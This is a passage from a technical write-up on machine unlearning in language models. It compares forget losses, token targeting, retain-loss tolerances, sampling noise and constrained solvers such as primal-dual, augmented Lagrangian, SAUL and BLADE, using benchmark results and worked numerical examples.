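Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested several forget terms on MUSE Books within their own constrained algorithm, which raises λ whenever the retain loss exceeds its ceiling. They ran each version once. The combined score is the harmonic mean of retained knowledge, one minus forget-set knowledge and one minus verbatim memorisation.

| Forget term | Forget-set knowledge | Verbatim memorisation | Retained knowledge | Combined score |
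|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped entropy | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| Entropy without the clamp | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| Preference loss | 0.457 | 0.997 | 0.662 | 0.009 |
| Logit margin | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Entropy without the clamp (second row) came within 0.043 of the full method, which doesn't support their conclusion that only clamped entropy works in this framework. The clamp probably helps a little, but the large gap is between the entropy terms and the rest. The constraint matters too, since clamped entropy scored only 0.233 without it.

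Gradient ascent and the logit margin scored low because they destroyed the retained knowledge together with the novels, while the preference loss scored low because it left the novels almost word for word intact, though it kept the retained knowledge. Text length may explain why the preference loss removed so little. The training texts were up to 2,048 tokens long, and at that length, with β = 0.1, a rise of 0.03 nats per token cuts W below half a percent. After that rise, a 50-token extract that started at 0.99 per token would still have a probability of about 0.14. The same paper also runs the preference loss as an ordinary baseline with a fixed retain weight, where it lowered verbatim memorisation to 0.342 and scored 0.638, so the low score doesn't apply to the preference loss in general.

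The zero for the logit margin conflicts with the original results of Entesari and colleagues, who used a different solver. When they removed 10% of TOFU from Llama 3.2 3B, their combined measure of forgetting rose from 0.083 to 0.914, and model utility rose from 0.660 to 0.680. On MUSE News, the retained-knowledge score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 0.555 to 0.397, a real but partial loss. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues reran the method with its original solver, and it scored 0.600 on Books and 0.577 on News. The News score was the best of any method they tried, ahead of 0.544 for their own.

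Flattening can therefore work under a retain ceiling, at least with a solver suited to it. It most likely scored zero in the ablation because its loss is so large. A token with probability 0.99 has a margin of at least 15 and so a flattening loss of at least 224, whereas clamped entropy never exceeds 7.3. The ablation changed one design choice at a time, which suggests that λ kept settings chosen for the smaller loss. In the rerun on MUSE, λ responded to a violation ten times as fast, but the solvers also differ in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain. The conflicting results show that a forget term's score in one algorithm is weak evidence of how it will do in another. They don't show which term is better when each has a well-tuned solver. Testing that would require retuning λ for every term and repeating the runs over several seeds.

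### Which tokens to target

All these terms can apply to every token of the forbidden text, but much of any passage is words the model needs elsewhere. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk point out in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) that a model can predict frequent words such as "was" and "a" without having memorised anything. They correct for this by subtracting the accuracy (about 0.01 on TOFU) that the model's predictions would have against tokens drawn at random from the forget set.

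Their forget term penalises statistical dependence between the model's internal summary of the preceding text and the next token:

$$G=\frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

For m positions in a batch, K contains the similarity of each pair of summaries, L marks which pairs have the same next token, and H (here a matrix, not the entropy) centres them. With suitable similarity measures, the underlying quantity is zero only if the summaries carry no information about the next token. Full independence would also remove ordinary grammar from the forget texts, so training has to stop before reaching it. In the paper's simplified example, the model stops predicting "florist", "game" and "developer" but still predicts the other six tokens of the answer.

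Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, let the retained data decide which tokens to target. They define the conflict of a forget token i as

$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\bigl[R(\theta)-R^*+\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_{\min}\bigr]$$

where R is the total retain loss, R* its lowest value, ℓ_i the forget loss on the token and ℓ_min the lowest value that loss can take. A name or a date should have a low conflict, because the model can forget it without getting worse at other text. A word like "the" should have a high one.

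Computing κ for each token would take a separate training run, so a small scorer assigns each token a weight between 0 and 1 based on the model's internal state at that token. All weights start at 0.5. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the scorer. One penalty keeps the average weight near a preset share, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Because the scorer minimises the weighted forget loss, it gives higher weights to tokens whose loss the model can lower without hurting retention.

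The forget loss on each token, which they take from earlier work, has a finite end point:

$$\ell=p^{\beta}\log p,\qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\log p}=p^{\beta}(1+\beta\log p)$$

The push is zero when the token's probability p equals e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 for β = 1 and 0.00005 for β = 0.1. Below that point the push reverses and raises p, so the loss itself corrects overshooting.

They removed 10% of TOFU from Llama 3.1 8B and information about ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, and tuned every method's settings with the same automatic search. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers to several paraphrases of each question, and only the worst case counted. The main score is the percentage reduction in correct answers on the forget set minus the percentage reduction on the retain set. On TOFU, the loss with learned weights scored 91.7, from reductions of 95.2% on the forget set and 3.5% on the retain set.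 The same kind of loss without learned weights scored 62.1. The gap was smaller for the famous people, with scores of 58.7 with learned weights and 51.9 without, and correct answers on the retain set fell by 22.7%.

A further test on Llama 3.2 1B separated the choice of tokens from the choice of loss. It used reference labels that mark the tokens carrying the facts.

| Token weights | Gradient ascent | Loss with an end point |
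|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.5 |
| Learned | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Reference labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Using the learned weight in the exponent as well raised the score from 58.5 to 78.1. Yüce and colleagues stress that even perfect labels can't make gradient ascent work well. The table supports this, but it also shows that the better loss needs labels, since without them it reached only 41.5, close to the roughly 40 that gradient ascent scored with labels. These are single runs, and the gains were weaker on the smallest forget sets, which give the scorer little to learn from.

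Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, are more selective still. A language model marks the sensitive spans, and training targets only the first three tokens of each. At those positions it pulls the 5,000 largest logits towards a common value:

$$G=\frac1K\sum_{i\in\text{top }K}(z_i-c)^2,\qquad K=5000$$

A KL term keeps the predictions for unmarked words close to the original, and the rest of each span gets no training signal. In the ablations, flattening only the largest logit destroyed the model's utility, while using more than three tokens or 5,000 logits brought almost no further benefit.

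Targeting only the first three tokens suits names and dates, which are often only a few tokens long. It seems riskier for a page of a novel, where a user who supplies those three tokens may get the rest, as in the earlier 50-token example. Their results hint at a limit, since forget quality on the 5% TOFU task fell from 0.71 to 0.14 when they targeted the first quarter of each span instead of a fixed three tokens. For verbatim text, it is probably safer to spread the targets through the whole passage. Lowering ten distinctive words to a probability of 0.1 each brings the probability of the whole passage down to 10⁻¹⁰ or less.

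### When the output turns into noise

A near-uniform prediction reveals nothing about the forbidden text, but no model retrained without that text would make such a prediction. A retrained Llama 3.2 1B still gives the correct answers in the 10% TOFU forget set a length-normalised probability of 0.12, because much of their wording is predictable. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured 0.009 after unlearning with clamped entropy.

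In the TOFU experiments by Entesari and colleagues, a language model graded the fluency of Llama 3.1 8B at 7.7 out of 10 after flattening and 9.8 after retraining. They regard the drop as a by-product of successful forgetting, since it occurs only on forget prompts, but the retrained model never learned the facts either and still writes fluently. Zhang and colleagues came closer to the retrained model's behaviour by combining the preference loss with a retain loss. Their model answered forget questions with wrong facts in ordinary sentences. A retain ceiling can't detect a loss of fluency on forget prompts, because the retain loss doesn't measure the answers to them.

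Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, avoid noise by training towards a fixed refusal, "No idea". To keep the early updates small, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and never exceeds log 2. If the refusal token has probability q, the total size of the push on the logits is

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

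compared with 2(1 − q) for the ordinary loss. At q = 0.001 that is 0.007 against 2.0. A gentle start doesn't guarantee fluent output, however. When Yüce and colleagues tested this method on TOFU, it forgot even more than theirs, but its text became highly repetitive and beat the original model's in only 11% of comparisons.

Stopping recitation takes much less uncertainty than these methods aim for. If every position has an entropy of at least 1.72 nats, about 17% of the maximum for a 32,000-token vocabulary, no token can have a probability above 0.871, and the probability of a 50-token passage stays below the 0.1% cut-off. Llama 2 7B's perplexity of 9 on Wikipedia text corresponds to a loss of 2.2 nats per token, so ordinary prose is, on average, already harder to predict than this threshold requires. A clamp near 0.17 would therefore restrict fluent text far less than one at 0.7. It would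 still disturb words that grammar makes nearly certain, so it would work best on selected tokens, with a slightly higher threshold to make up for the positions it skips.

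## Setting the tolerance and choosing the data it is measured on

Every forget term can worsen the model's performance on the retained data, and the tolerance ε sets how much worsening is acceptable. The tolerance is easiest to judge as a change in perplexity. If the loss rises by ε nats per token, perplexity is multiplied by e^ε. In the earlier example, a 5% allowance on a starting loss of 2.0 nats lets the loss rise to 2.1, which raises perplexity from 7.4 to 8.2, or about 10.5%. A tolerance of 0.01 allows perplexity to rise by 1%, and a tolerance of 0.3 allows 35%.

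The effect compounds over a passage, so at a tolerance of 0.1 nats per token, the probability of a 50-token retained passage may fall by a factor of 148. This hardly matters for ordinary prose, which the model would practically never recite anyway. But the retain set may include text the model should be able to recite, such as a statute or a famous speech. The probability of such a passage could fall from 0.61 to 0.004. Keeping at least 90% of that probability requires a tolerance of about 0.002 nats per token.

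### Rules for setting the ceiling

Entesari and colleagues add a fixed fraction to the starting loss, and Cheng and colleagues impose an exact equality. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues base the limit on the model's recent loss, multiplying the average retain-set loss over three training steps by a chosen factor. When they reran the method of Entesari and colleagues, they instead picked fixed ceilings of 0.3 nats on TOFU and 1.5 on MUSE.

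These rules can give very different tolerances for the same model. The table shows the tolerance in nats for three starting losses, assuming the loss over the three training steps equals the starting loss.

| Rule | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% above the starting loss | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 times the recent loss | −0.0015 | −0.075 | −0.3 |
| 3.2 times the recent loss | 0.022 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
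| Fixed ceiling of 0.3 | 0.29 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Exact equality | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative tolerance puts the ceiling below the original model's retain loss, so training has to lower that loss before the model meets the constraint.

Models fine-tuned on TOFU often give the retained answers a probability near 0.99 per token, which is a loss of about 0.01 nats. Allowing that loss to rise by 5% leaves almost no room to forget anything, whereas the same 5% is a moderate tolerance on ordinary prose, where the loss is much higher. A tolerance stated in nats per token is easier to compare between models, because it always allows perplexity to rise by the same factor.

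Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say their rule needs no manual calibration across benchmarks, but they used a factor of 0.85 on TOFU and 3.2 on both MUSE and KnowUndo, a benchmark of copyrighted and private text. When they tried eight factors from 0.75 to 3.2 on each of three tasks, their combined score varied by at most 0.07 on MUSE Books and by less on the other two. They attribute this small variation to the multiplier, which rises when the ceiling is tight and falls when it is loose.

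Their forget term probably helps too. Clamped entropy stops raising the model's uncertainty about a token once it is high enough, so extra tolerance can go unused. On the privacy part of KnowUndo, the model met the ceiling early and the multiplier then decayed. A forget term with no end point would use all the available tolerance, so the size of the tolerance would matter more.

Another option is to require a minimum benchmark score, such as a minimum accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy is closer than loss to what users care about. But a count of correct answers has no useful gradient, so a minimum score can help someone choose among finished models, though it can't guide training directly.

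### How much forgetting a tolerance buys

A rough calculation shows how forgetting grows with the tolerance. It is a local approximation, which assumes that the original model is at a minimum of the retain loss and that the weights move only a little. If the weights change by a small amount d, the retain loss rises by about ½dᵀHd. The matrix H is the curvature of the retain loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. Let g be the gradient of −log p, where p is the generation probability of the forbidden passage. The change d then lowers log p by about gᵀd, and the best change solves

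$$\max_d\ g^{\top}d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd\le\varepsilon$$

Setting the gradient of the Lagrangian to zero gives g = λHd, so the best direction is H⁻¹g. Making the step long enough to use the whole tolerance gives

$$d=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}g,\qquad \lambda=\sqrt{\frac{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}{2\varepsilon}},\qquad \text{fall in }\log p=\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g}$$

Forgetting grows with the square root of the tolerance, so four times the tolerance buys twice the forgetting.

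Suppose a model has only two weights, with H = diag(100, 1) and g = (10, 2). Changing the first weight affects the forbidden passage more than changing the second by the same amount, but it also does a hundred times as much damage on the retained data. For this model, gᵀH⁻¹g = 10²/100 + 2²/1 = 5.

| Tolerance | Rise in perplexity | Fall in log-probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 10 |
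| 0.1 | 10.5% | 1.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 49% | 2.0 | 2.5 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the best step is (0.02, 0.4), which mostly moves the second weight because changing it affects the retained data less. A step along g, as in plain gradient ascent, lowers log-probability by only 0.47 nats at the same tolerance, because the change to the first weight uses up nearly all of it. The multiplier falls as the tolerance grows, so another 0.01 nats of tolerance adds about 0.05 nats of forgetting at ε = 0.1 but only about 0.025 at ε = 0.4.

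Real models don't follow the square-root rule exactly. If a model recites a passage almost with certainty, g is small at first and grows as the passage becomes less likely, so forgetting may initially increase faster than the square root of the tolerance. The original model is also rarely at an exact minimum for the chosen retain set, so some forgetting may be possible without raising the retain loss. The approximation also fails for large steps. In *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), some updates satisfied a retain constraint in the linearised problem but broke it in the actual model, and lowering the learning rate fixed this. The rule is useful for spacing out trial tolerances, but the loss still has to be measured.

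The curvature H also describes only the texts in the retain set. Suppose some texts outside the set have curvature diag(1, 50). The step (0.02, 0.4) raises the measured retain loss by 0.1 nats, but the loss on those texts by 4.0 nats. Moving in a direction with low measured curvature may be harmless, or the retain set may lack the texts whose loss would rise.

### What an average hides

Damage can also go unnoticed inside the retain set, because the tolerance limits only the average loss. If the set contains 1,000 texts of equal length, a tolerance of 0.1 nats per token permits 20 of them to worsen by 5 nats per token each while the other 980 stay the same. Perplexity on those 20 texts would rise 148-fold. If training also improves the other texts by 0.05 nats per token each, 29 texts can worsen by 5 nats per token within the same tolerance.

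The damage does tend to concentrate in this way. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close each retained example was to the forget set in the model's internal representations, and how much the model's answer to it changed after unlearning. Closer examples suffered more. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) divides its retained questions into tiers by meaning, with s0 apparently the closest to the forgotten topic. These are the accuracies, in percent, for a Llama model made to forget Steve Jobs's medical history:

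| | s0 | s1–10 | s11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 52.0 | 61.6 | 78.4 | 58.0 |
| Gradient difference | 28.0 | 56.0 | 71.2 | 57.2 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 28.0 | 48.0 | 72.8 | 58.2 |

A floor of 57% on MMLU would accept both unlearned models, although each had lost nearly half its accuracy on tier s0.

Cheng and colleagues studied the problem in classifiers, mostly of images. In one experiment, they made a network that sorted pictures into 20 broad classes forget aquarium fish. The related data were the four other kinds of fish, and the unrelated data were the other 95 kinds of image. One existing method, DELETE, left training accuracy at 98.4% on the unrelated images but only 3.6% on the other fish. The average accuracy over all 99 retained kinds was still 94.5%.

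Their own first stage, which constrains only the unrelated images, had the same effect. Training accuracy fell to zero on aquarium fish and to 0.1% on the other fish, while it stayed at 100% on the unrelated images. So even a tolerance of zero allowed complete forgetting, but only because the constraint left out the images most at risk. When they included the other fish in the same average, training accuracy on aquarium fish rose to 7.1%, and test accuracy on the other fish was 72.8%, down from 80% originally.

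Their second stage restores the model's performance on the related data. The plain version removes from each update any component that would, to first order, change the average loss on the forget set or on the unrelated images. The average forget loss held steady, but the individual losses spread out around it, and accuracy on the forget set rose from zero to 18.9% on the training images and 14.3% on the test images.

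To prevent this, they sort the individual forget losses before and after the update and penalise the differences:

$$W_2=\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

where a and b are the two sorted lists of N losses. With 20 classes, a correctly classified image has a loss of at most log 20, or about 3. If every forgotten image starts with a loss of at least 8, each one that becomes recognisable again must move by at least 5 and add at least 25 to the sum. Keeping the average squared difference below 1 therefore keeps accuracy below 4%. With the penalty, test accuracy on the forget set was 2.3%. The repair was weaker, though, with test accuracy on the other fish at 78.2% instead of 87.0%.

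The same squaring can protect the retain set. There, one can compare each text with itself instead of sorting, and count only the texts that got worse:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\ \ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta_0)\bigr)^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on text i. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 texts, no single text can worsen by more than 3.2 nats, and improvements elsewhere can't offset the damage. This is much stricter than a ceiling on the average, so it will usually permit less forgetting.

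### Which texts to retain

A retain set should include text closely related to the forget set, because general prose alone would miss most of the damage to the model's handling of similar text. If the forget set is one novel, the related text might be the author's other books, reviews of the novel and similar fiction by other writers. The retain set should also include ordinary text of the kinds the model will process in use, so that unrelated abilities are measured too.

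Neighbours make forgetting harder, as *How Hard Can It Be?* confirms for question answering. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the forget and retain sets in several benchmarks, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the weighted word frequencies match exactly. The score was 0.957 for MUSE News, 0.391 for MUSE Books and between 0.17 and 0.45 for TOFU. They suspect this overlap explains why their method and others do worse on News. A few benchmarks can't establish that, but a high score suggests that a tight tolerance may allow little forgetting.

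The retain set should not contain the forbidden text. Reviews and encyclopaedias often quote a book, and if those quotations stay in the retain set, the constraint protects sentences that the forget term is meant to remove. Searching for long word sequences that appear in both the retain set and the forget set will find most of these quotations.

*What Should LLMs Forget* samples close neighbours more often during training to give them more protection. This also changes the average retain loss measured in training. If neighbours make up 2% of the retain set but 20% of each batch, their losses count ten times as much in that average. The starting loss must be measured with the same proportions, or the ceiling will allow a larger or smaller increase in loss than the stated tolerance.

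Training may not need many retained texts. *RA²* (2026) compared sets of 25 to 500 Wikipedia examples, repeating the smaller sets more often to keep the number of presentations the same. MMLU accuracy was 56.0% with 25 examples, 52.9% with 250 and 56.6% with 500, so it did not fall steadily as the set shrank. One measure of knowledge close to the forget set was higher with 25 examples (51.8%) than with 500 (41.8%).

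The texts used to measure damage and check the loss ceiling should be kept out of training. A model can memorise 25 texts that are repeated in training, and their loss then falls even if the loss on similar texts is rising.

### Several ceilings instead of one

The simplest protection for a small group of texts is a ceiling of its own. For groups R₁, R₂ and so on, the constraint becomes

$$L_{R_j}(\theta)\le L_{R_j}(\theta_0)+\varepsilon_j\qquad\text{for every group } j$$

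If neighbours are 2% of the retain set, a single tolerance of 0.1 nats lets their average loss rise by 5 nats. A separate tolerance for the neighbours can limit that rise to 0.2 nats, which is still more than the general text is allowed. Each group also has its own multiplier.

The split between related and unrelated data need not be perfect. When Cheng and colleagues moved a random 20% of the related images into the unrelated group, test accuracy on the related images fell from 78.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on the forget set rose from 2.3% to 5.0%. They also corrected a text classifier that biased training had taught to label toxic comments about LGBTQ people as normal. Test accuracy on harmless comments about the same group then fell from 95.5% to 85.9%, while accuracy on all other comments fell by only 0.4 points. The larger drop is easy to see when that group is measured separately,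 but could go unnoticed in an average over a large dataset.

A provider that handles removal requests one after another may also want to limit how much later updates change the results of earlier requests. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* gives each earlier request i a tolerance ε_i and requires its forget loss to stay within ε_i of the value it had when its own unlearning ended. The limit applies in both directions because a change in one can bring the text back and a change in the other can cause needless damage.

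### Sampling noise

A tolerance of 0.1 is useful only if one can measure a change of 0.1. The algorithm of Entesari and colleagues compares the ceiling with the loss on each small batch of retained data. If the loss varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over a batch of 32 texts has a standard error of 0.09, almost as large as the tolerance. An algorithm that adjusts its multiplier after every batch would therefore be responding partly to chance differences between batches.

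The final check can be much more precise because it can compare the original and unlearned models on the same texts. Some texts are hard for both models, and subtracting the original model's loss on each text removes that variation. If the changes in loss have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, 100 texts give a standard error of 0.01 nats. If the losses themselves have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, comparing the unlearned model's average loss with a fixed ceiling would take 2,500 texts for the same precision.

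Damage is even harder to measure when it is concentrated in a few texts. In the example where 20 of 1,000 texts worsen by 5 nats, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.7. A batch of 32 has about a 52% chance of containing none of the 20, in which case it shows no damage. Enlarging the random sample improves the estimate only slowly, so it is better to measure the groups at risk separately.

Training also adds noise. In *RA²*, MMLU accuracy varied by 3.7 points between runs that differed only in which retained examples they used, so a single run that passes a benchmark floor by one point is weak evidence that the method will pass it again.

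### When there is no retained data

Someone who has only the released weights and the passages to remove can't measure the retain loss. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that this information is not always enough to match a retrained model. They use a learner that takes labelled points on a line and returns the leftmost positive one. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the model "3". After the point at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. An unlearning algorithm that receives only the model and the deleted point gets the same input in both cases, so it can't tell which answer is right.

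The proof extends this to N datasets that produce the same model but whose retrained models are well separated. The algorithm has the same output distribution for all N datasets, so it gives at least one of the N correct regions a probability of at most 1/N. Retraining would put almost all the probability in that region. The Rényi divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, is therefore at least about log N.

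For some learners, no fixed limit on the divergence is possible. A support vector machine, for example, is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. Deleting one example can move its retrained solution arbitrarily far, depending on data that can't be inferred from the trained model.

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much a model would have to store to avoid the problem. If the learner on a line has 1,024 possible positions for every example in the dataset, the ordinary model contains 10 bits of information about its data, on the distribution of datasets they analyse. Supporting exact removal of up to 100 examples requires at least 1,000 bits.

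This result applies to guarantees of matching a retrained model for every dataset and every request. It doesn't rule out making a passage improbable using the forget set alone, as gradient ascent does. It also doesn't rule out such guarantees for models that store enough about their training data. Large language models do memorise a lot, but whether an unlearning algorithm could use what they store is an open question.

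Substitute data can fill part of the gap. Radić and colleagues list methods that generate artificial examples or use a related dataset. For a language model, the obvious substitutes are public text and samples generated by the model before unlearning. Samples show how much the model's behaviour has changed, but they may rarely cover specialised subjects. They may also contain the forbidden passages, so they need the same search for shared word sequences.

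### Choosing a forget threshold

If the constraint is on forgetting instead, someone has to decide how much forgetting is enough. Choi and colleagues choose the threshold by trial. On TOFU they tried values from 5 to 30 and settled on 10, looking for settings that brought the ROUGE score on the forget set to about 0.03 while preserving the retained answers. They used 55 on MUSE Books, 40 on MUSE News and 0.0015 on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, so the threshold for one task is a poor guide to the threshold for another. They acknowledge that nobody has yet developed an automatic or theoretical rule for setting the threshold.

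Choi and colleagues' target also seems stricter than their principle of forgetting no more than necessary requires. On the smallest TOFU forget set, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured a ROUGE score of 0.41 and an average probability per token of 0.17 for a retrained Llama 3.2 1B, the model that Choi and colleagues mainly use. That probability corresponds to a loss of at least 1.8 nats per token. If the target threshold of 10 is also in nats per token, it requires an average token probability of about 0.00005.

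Two reference points give a more meaningful threshold. The extraction cut-off, calculated earlier as 0.138 nats per token for a 50-token passage, sets a minimum. Text the model has never seen gives a more natural target, as in the stopping rule of Jang and colleagues. For a novel, this could be fiction in the same style published after the model's training data ends. A loss at the lower end of the range for such text is enough, because some unfamiliar passages are also easy to predict. Either threshold should apply to each passage separately.

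### A procedure

1. **Measure the noise.** Set aside texts from each group that training will not use. Do a short trial run, compute the change in loss on each text, and add texts until the standard error is about a tenth of the smallest tolerance under consideration. Repeat the trial with two or three random seeds to see how much the results vary.
2. **Set a ceiling for each group.** General text might get 0.1 nats and close neighbours 0.2. Allow for the noise by accepting a model only if its measured rise is at least two standard errors below the tolerance. With a standard error of 0.01, a tolerance of 0.1 then means a measured rise of at most 0.08. For texts that the model should still recite, set a minimum generation probability instead.
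3. **Sweep the tolerance.** Start from the original model each time and scale all the group tolerances together. Factors of four, such as 0.025, 0.1 and 0.4 for general text, are a sensible first spacing, because the square-root rule predicts that each step doubles the forgetting.
4. **Plot forgetting against damage.** On one axis, put the highest log-probability that any forbidden passage still has. On the other, put the measured rise in loss, with one curve for each group. When comparing two methods, read their curves at the same level of damage.
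5. **Choose the smallest tolerance at which every passage meets the forget threshold.** If none does, look at which group has the largest multiplier, since relaxing its ceiling should gain the most forgetting per nat. If that damage is unacceptable, a different forget term or a smaller forget set is a better next step than a higher ceiling. Then test the chosen model once on fresh texts, because picking the best of many runs favours those that were lucky on the first set.

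## Solving the constrained problem step by step

Constrained solvers adjust the multiplier λ, the weight on the retain loss, during training. Most raise λ while the retain loss is above its ceiling and lower λ while the loss is below it.

### The primal-dual algorithm

The textbook method, dual ascent, finds the best model for the current λ, changes λ once, and repeats. With a language model, every repetition would be a full training run. Entesari and colleagues do one long minimisation at the start and take single steps after that:

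1. **Warm up.** Hold λ at its starting value λ₀ and train for a preset number of passes on G + λ₀L_R, where G is the forget term and L_R the retain loss.
2. **Update the weights once.** Draw a batch of forget texts and a batch of retained texts, and move the weights a small step against ∇G + λ∇L_R.
3. **Update the multiplier once.** Add η(L_R − c) to λ, where L_R is the loss on the retained batch, c is the ceiling and η is the dual step.
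4. **Project.** If λ has become negative, set it to zero.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 until the run ends.

Here are three updates with a ceiling of 2.1, a dual step of 10 and a starting multiplier of 1:

| Update | Retain loss | Distance from ceiling | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | +0.20 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.15 | +0.05 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.05 | −0.05 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

At the second update, λ rises again because the loss, though falling, is still above the ceiling. As long as λ has not hit zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of the loss's signed distances from the ceiling so far. It can therefore settle at a positive value only once new distances average zero.

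The algorithm returns the weights from its last update, which may break the constraint. In the trace, this would happen if the run ended after the second update. It is safer to save checkpoints and, from those that stay within the ceiling on held-out text, choose the one that forgets most.

The warm-up also needs care, because it minimises an ordinary weighted sum with fixed weight λ₀. If λ₀ is too low for a strong forget term, the model may collapse before the multiplier is first updated. A high λ₀ slows the start somewhat, but later updates lower λ when the loss on retained data is below the ceiling.

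### The augmented Lagrangian

A multiplier that sums past violations reacts late. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty that reacts at once. Write r = L_R − c for the distance from the ceiling and ρ for the strength of the penalty. The objective is G plus

$$\begin{cases}\lambda r+\dfrac{\rho}{2}r^2 & \text{if } \lambda+\rho r>0\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda^2}{2\rho} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

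In the first case, the gradient of the added term is (λ + ρr)∇L_R. This is the gradient the plain method would use after a dual step of ρ on λ, so the penalty applies the new multiplier one update early. In the trace with ρ = 10, the first update would weight the retain gradient by 3 instead of 1.

The penalty also damps oscillation. Take the earlier problem with one weight θ, where the forget term is −θ, the retain rise is θ² and the tolerance ε is 0.1. The solution has a multiplier λ* of about 1.58. If x is a small deviation of θ from its best value, then in the limit of small steps

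$$x''+(2\lambda^*+4\rho\varepsilon)\,x'+4\eta\varepsilon\,x=0$$

where η is now the dual step relative to the weight step. This is the equation of a spring with friction, and it oscillates when the square of the friction is less than four times the stiffness. With η = 10 the stiffness is 4. Without a penalty the friction is 3.16, whose square is 10, so the weight swings back and forth around its best value. With ρ = 10 the friction is 7.16, whose square is 51, and the swings disappear.

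With the penalty, the method can find a model that no multiplier selects on its own. In the example with models A, B and C, B was the correct choice at a tolerance of 0.1, but λ oscillated around 100 and the minimisation selected A or C. With λ = 100 and ρ = 2,000, the objective is −2.5 for A, −4 for B and 0 for C, so the minimisation now selects B. Because B's retain loss is exactly at the ceiling, λ stays at 100.

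### SAUL: a multiplier that can switch forgetting off

Choi and colleagues put the constraint on the other side, requiring the forget loss L_F to reach a threshold a. Their multiplier, λ_F here, therefore weights the forgetting. Each update of their algorithm, SAUL, has four steps:

1. Compute one gradient for the retain loss and one for the forget loss, both at the current weights.
2. Replace λ_F with λ_F + ρ(a − L_F), or with zero if that is negative.
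3. If λ_F is positive, take a step that raises the forget loss. If it is zero, skip this step.
4. Take a step that lowers the retain loss.

Suppose the threshold is 10, ρ is 0.001 and λ_F starts at 0.01. If the forget loss is 4, 12, 16 and 18 at four successive updates, λ_F becomes 0.016, 0.014, 0.008 and 0, and the forget update then switches off. The loss passed the threshold at the second update, but λ_F took two more updates to fall to 0, so the model forgets somewhat more than the threshold requires.

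How long this takes depends on the starting value of λ_F. The smallest TOFU task has 40 questions, so ten passes at a batch size of 8 give 50 updates. Choi and colleagues use ρ = 0.001 for this task. If λ_F started at 1, the value they use for MUSE Books, the forget loss would have to exceed the threshold by 20 on average for the switch to turn off before the run ended.

The overall size of λ_F has little effect because SAUL keeps separate AdamW statistics for the two losses. AdamW divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so tripling every forget gradient leaves the steps practically unchanged. The steps do depend on whether λ_F is higher or lower than it was earlier in the run, and on whether it is zero.

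SAUL also uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights. The retention gradient uses the shift that raises the retain loss most, and the forgetting gradient uses the shift that makes the forbidden text easiest to recover. This is meant to make both retention and forgetting robust to small changes in the weights.

Choi and colleagues removed these parts in turn on the 1% TOFU task, using a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and compared the versions after tuning each to a similar level of forgetting. The score is the harmonic mean of GPT-graded accuracy on retained authors, real authors and world facts. The version without SAM apparently dropped only the shift on the forget side, since its settings still include one on the retain side.

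| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full SAUL | 72.8 |
| No forget-side shift | 66.0 |
| No multiplier | 57.3 |
| Neither | 61.2 |

The multiplier helps most, and the forget-side shift helps only when the multiplier limits it. Without the multiplier, accuracy on real authors fell from 71.4% to 41.4%, while accuracy on retained authors fell only from 68.3% to 65.0%. Adding the same kind of multiplier to three other methods raised their scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points.

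### BLADE: repair first, then forget

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues return to a ceiling on the retain loss and nest one loop inside another. Each round of BLADE works as follows:

1. **Repair.** Take three ordinary training steps on retained text.
2. **Measure.** Compute r, the distance from the ceiling, on a fresh batch of retained text.
3. **Forget.** Take one step on the forget term plus λr, plus a quadratic penalty that applies only above the ceiling.
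4. **Adjust the multiplier.** Raise it quickly after a violation and lower it slowly otherwise:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\begin{cases}\lambda+\rho r & \text{if } r>0\\ \lambda+0.1\,\rho r & \text{if } r\le 0\end{cases}$$

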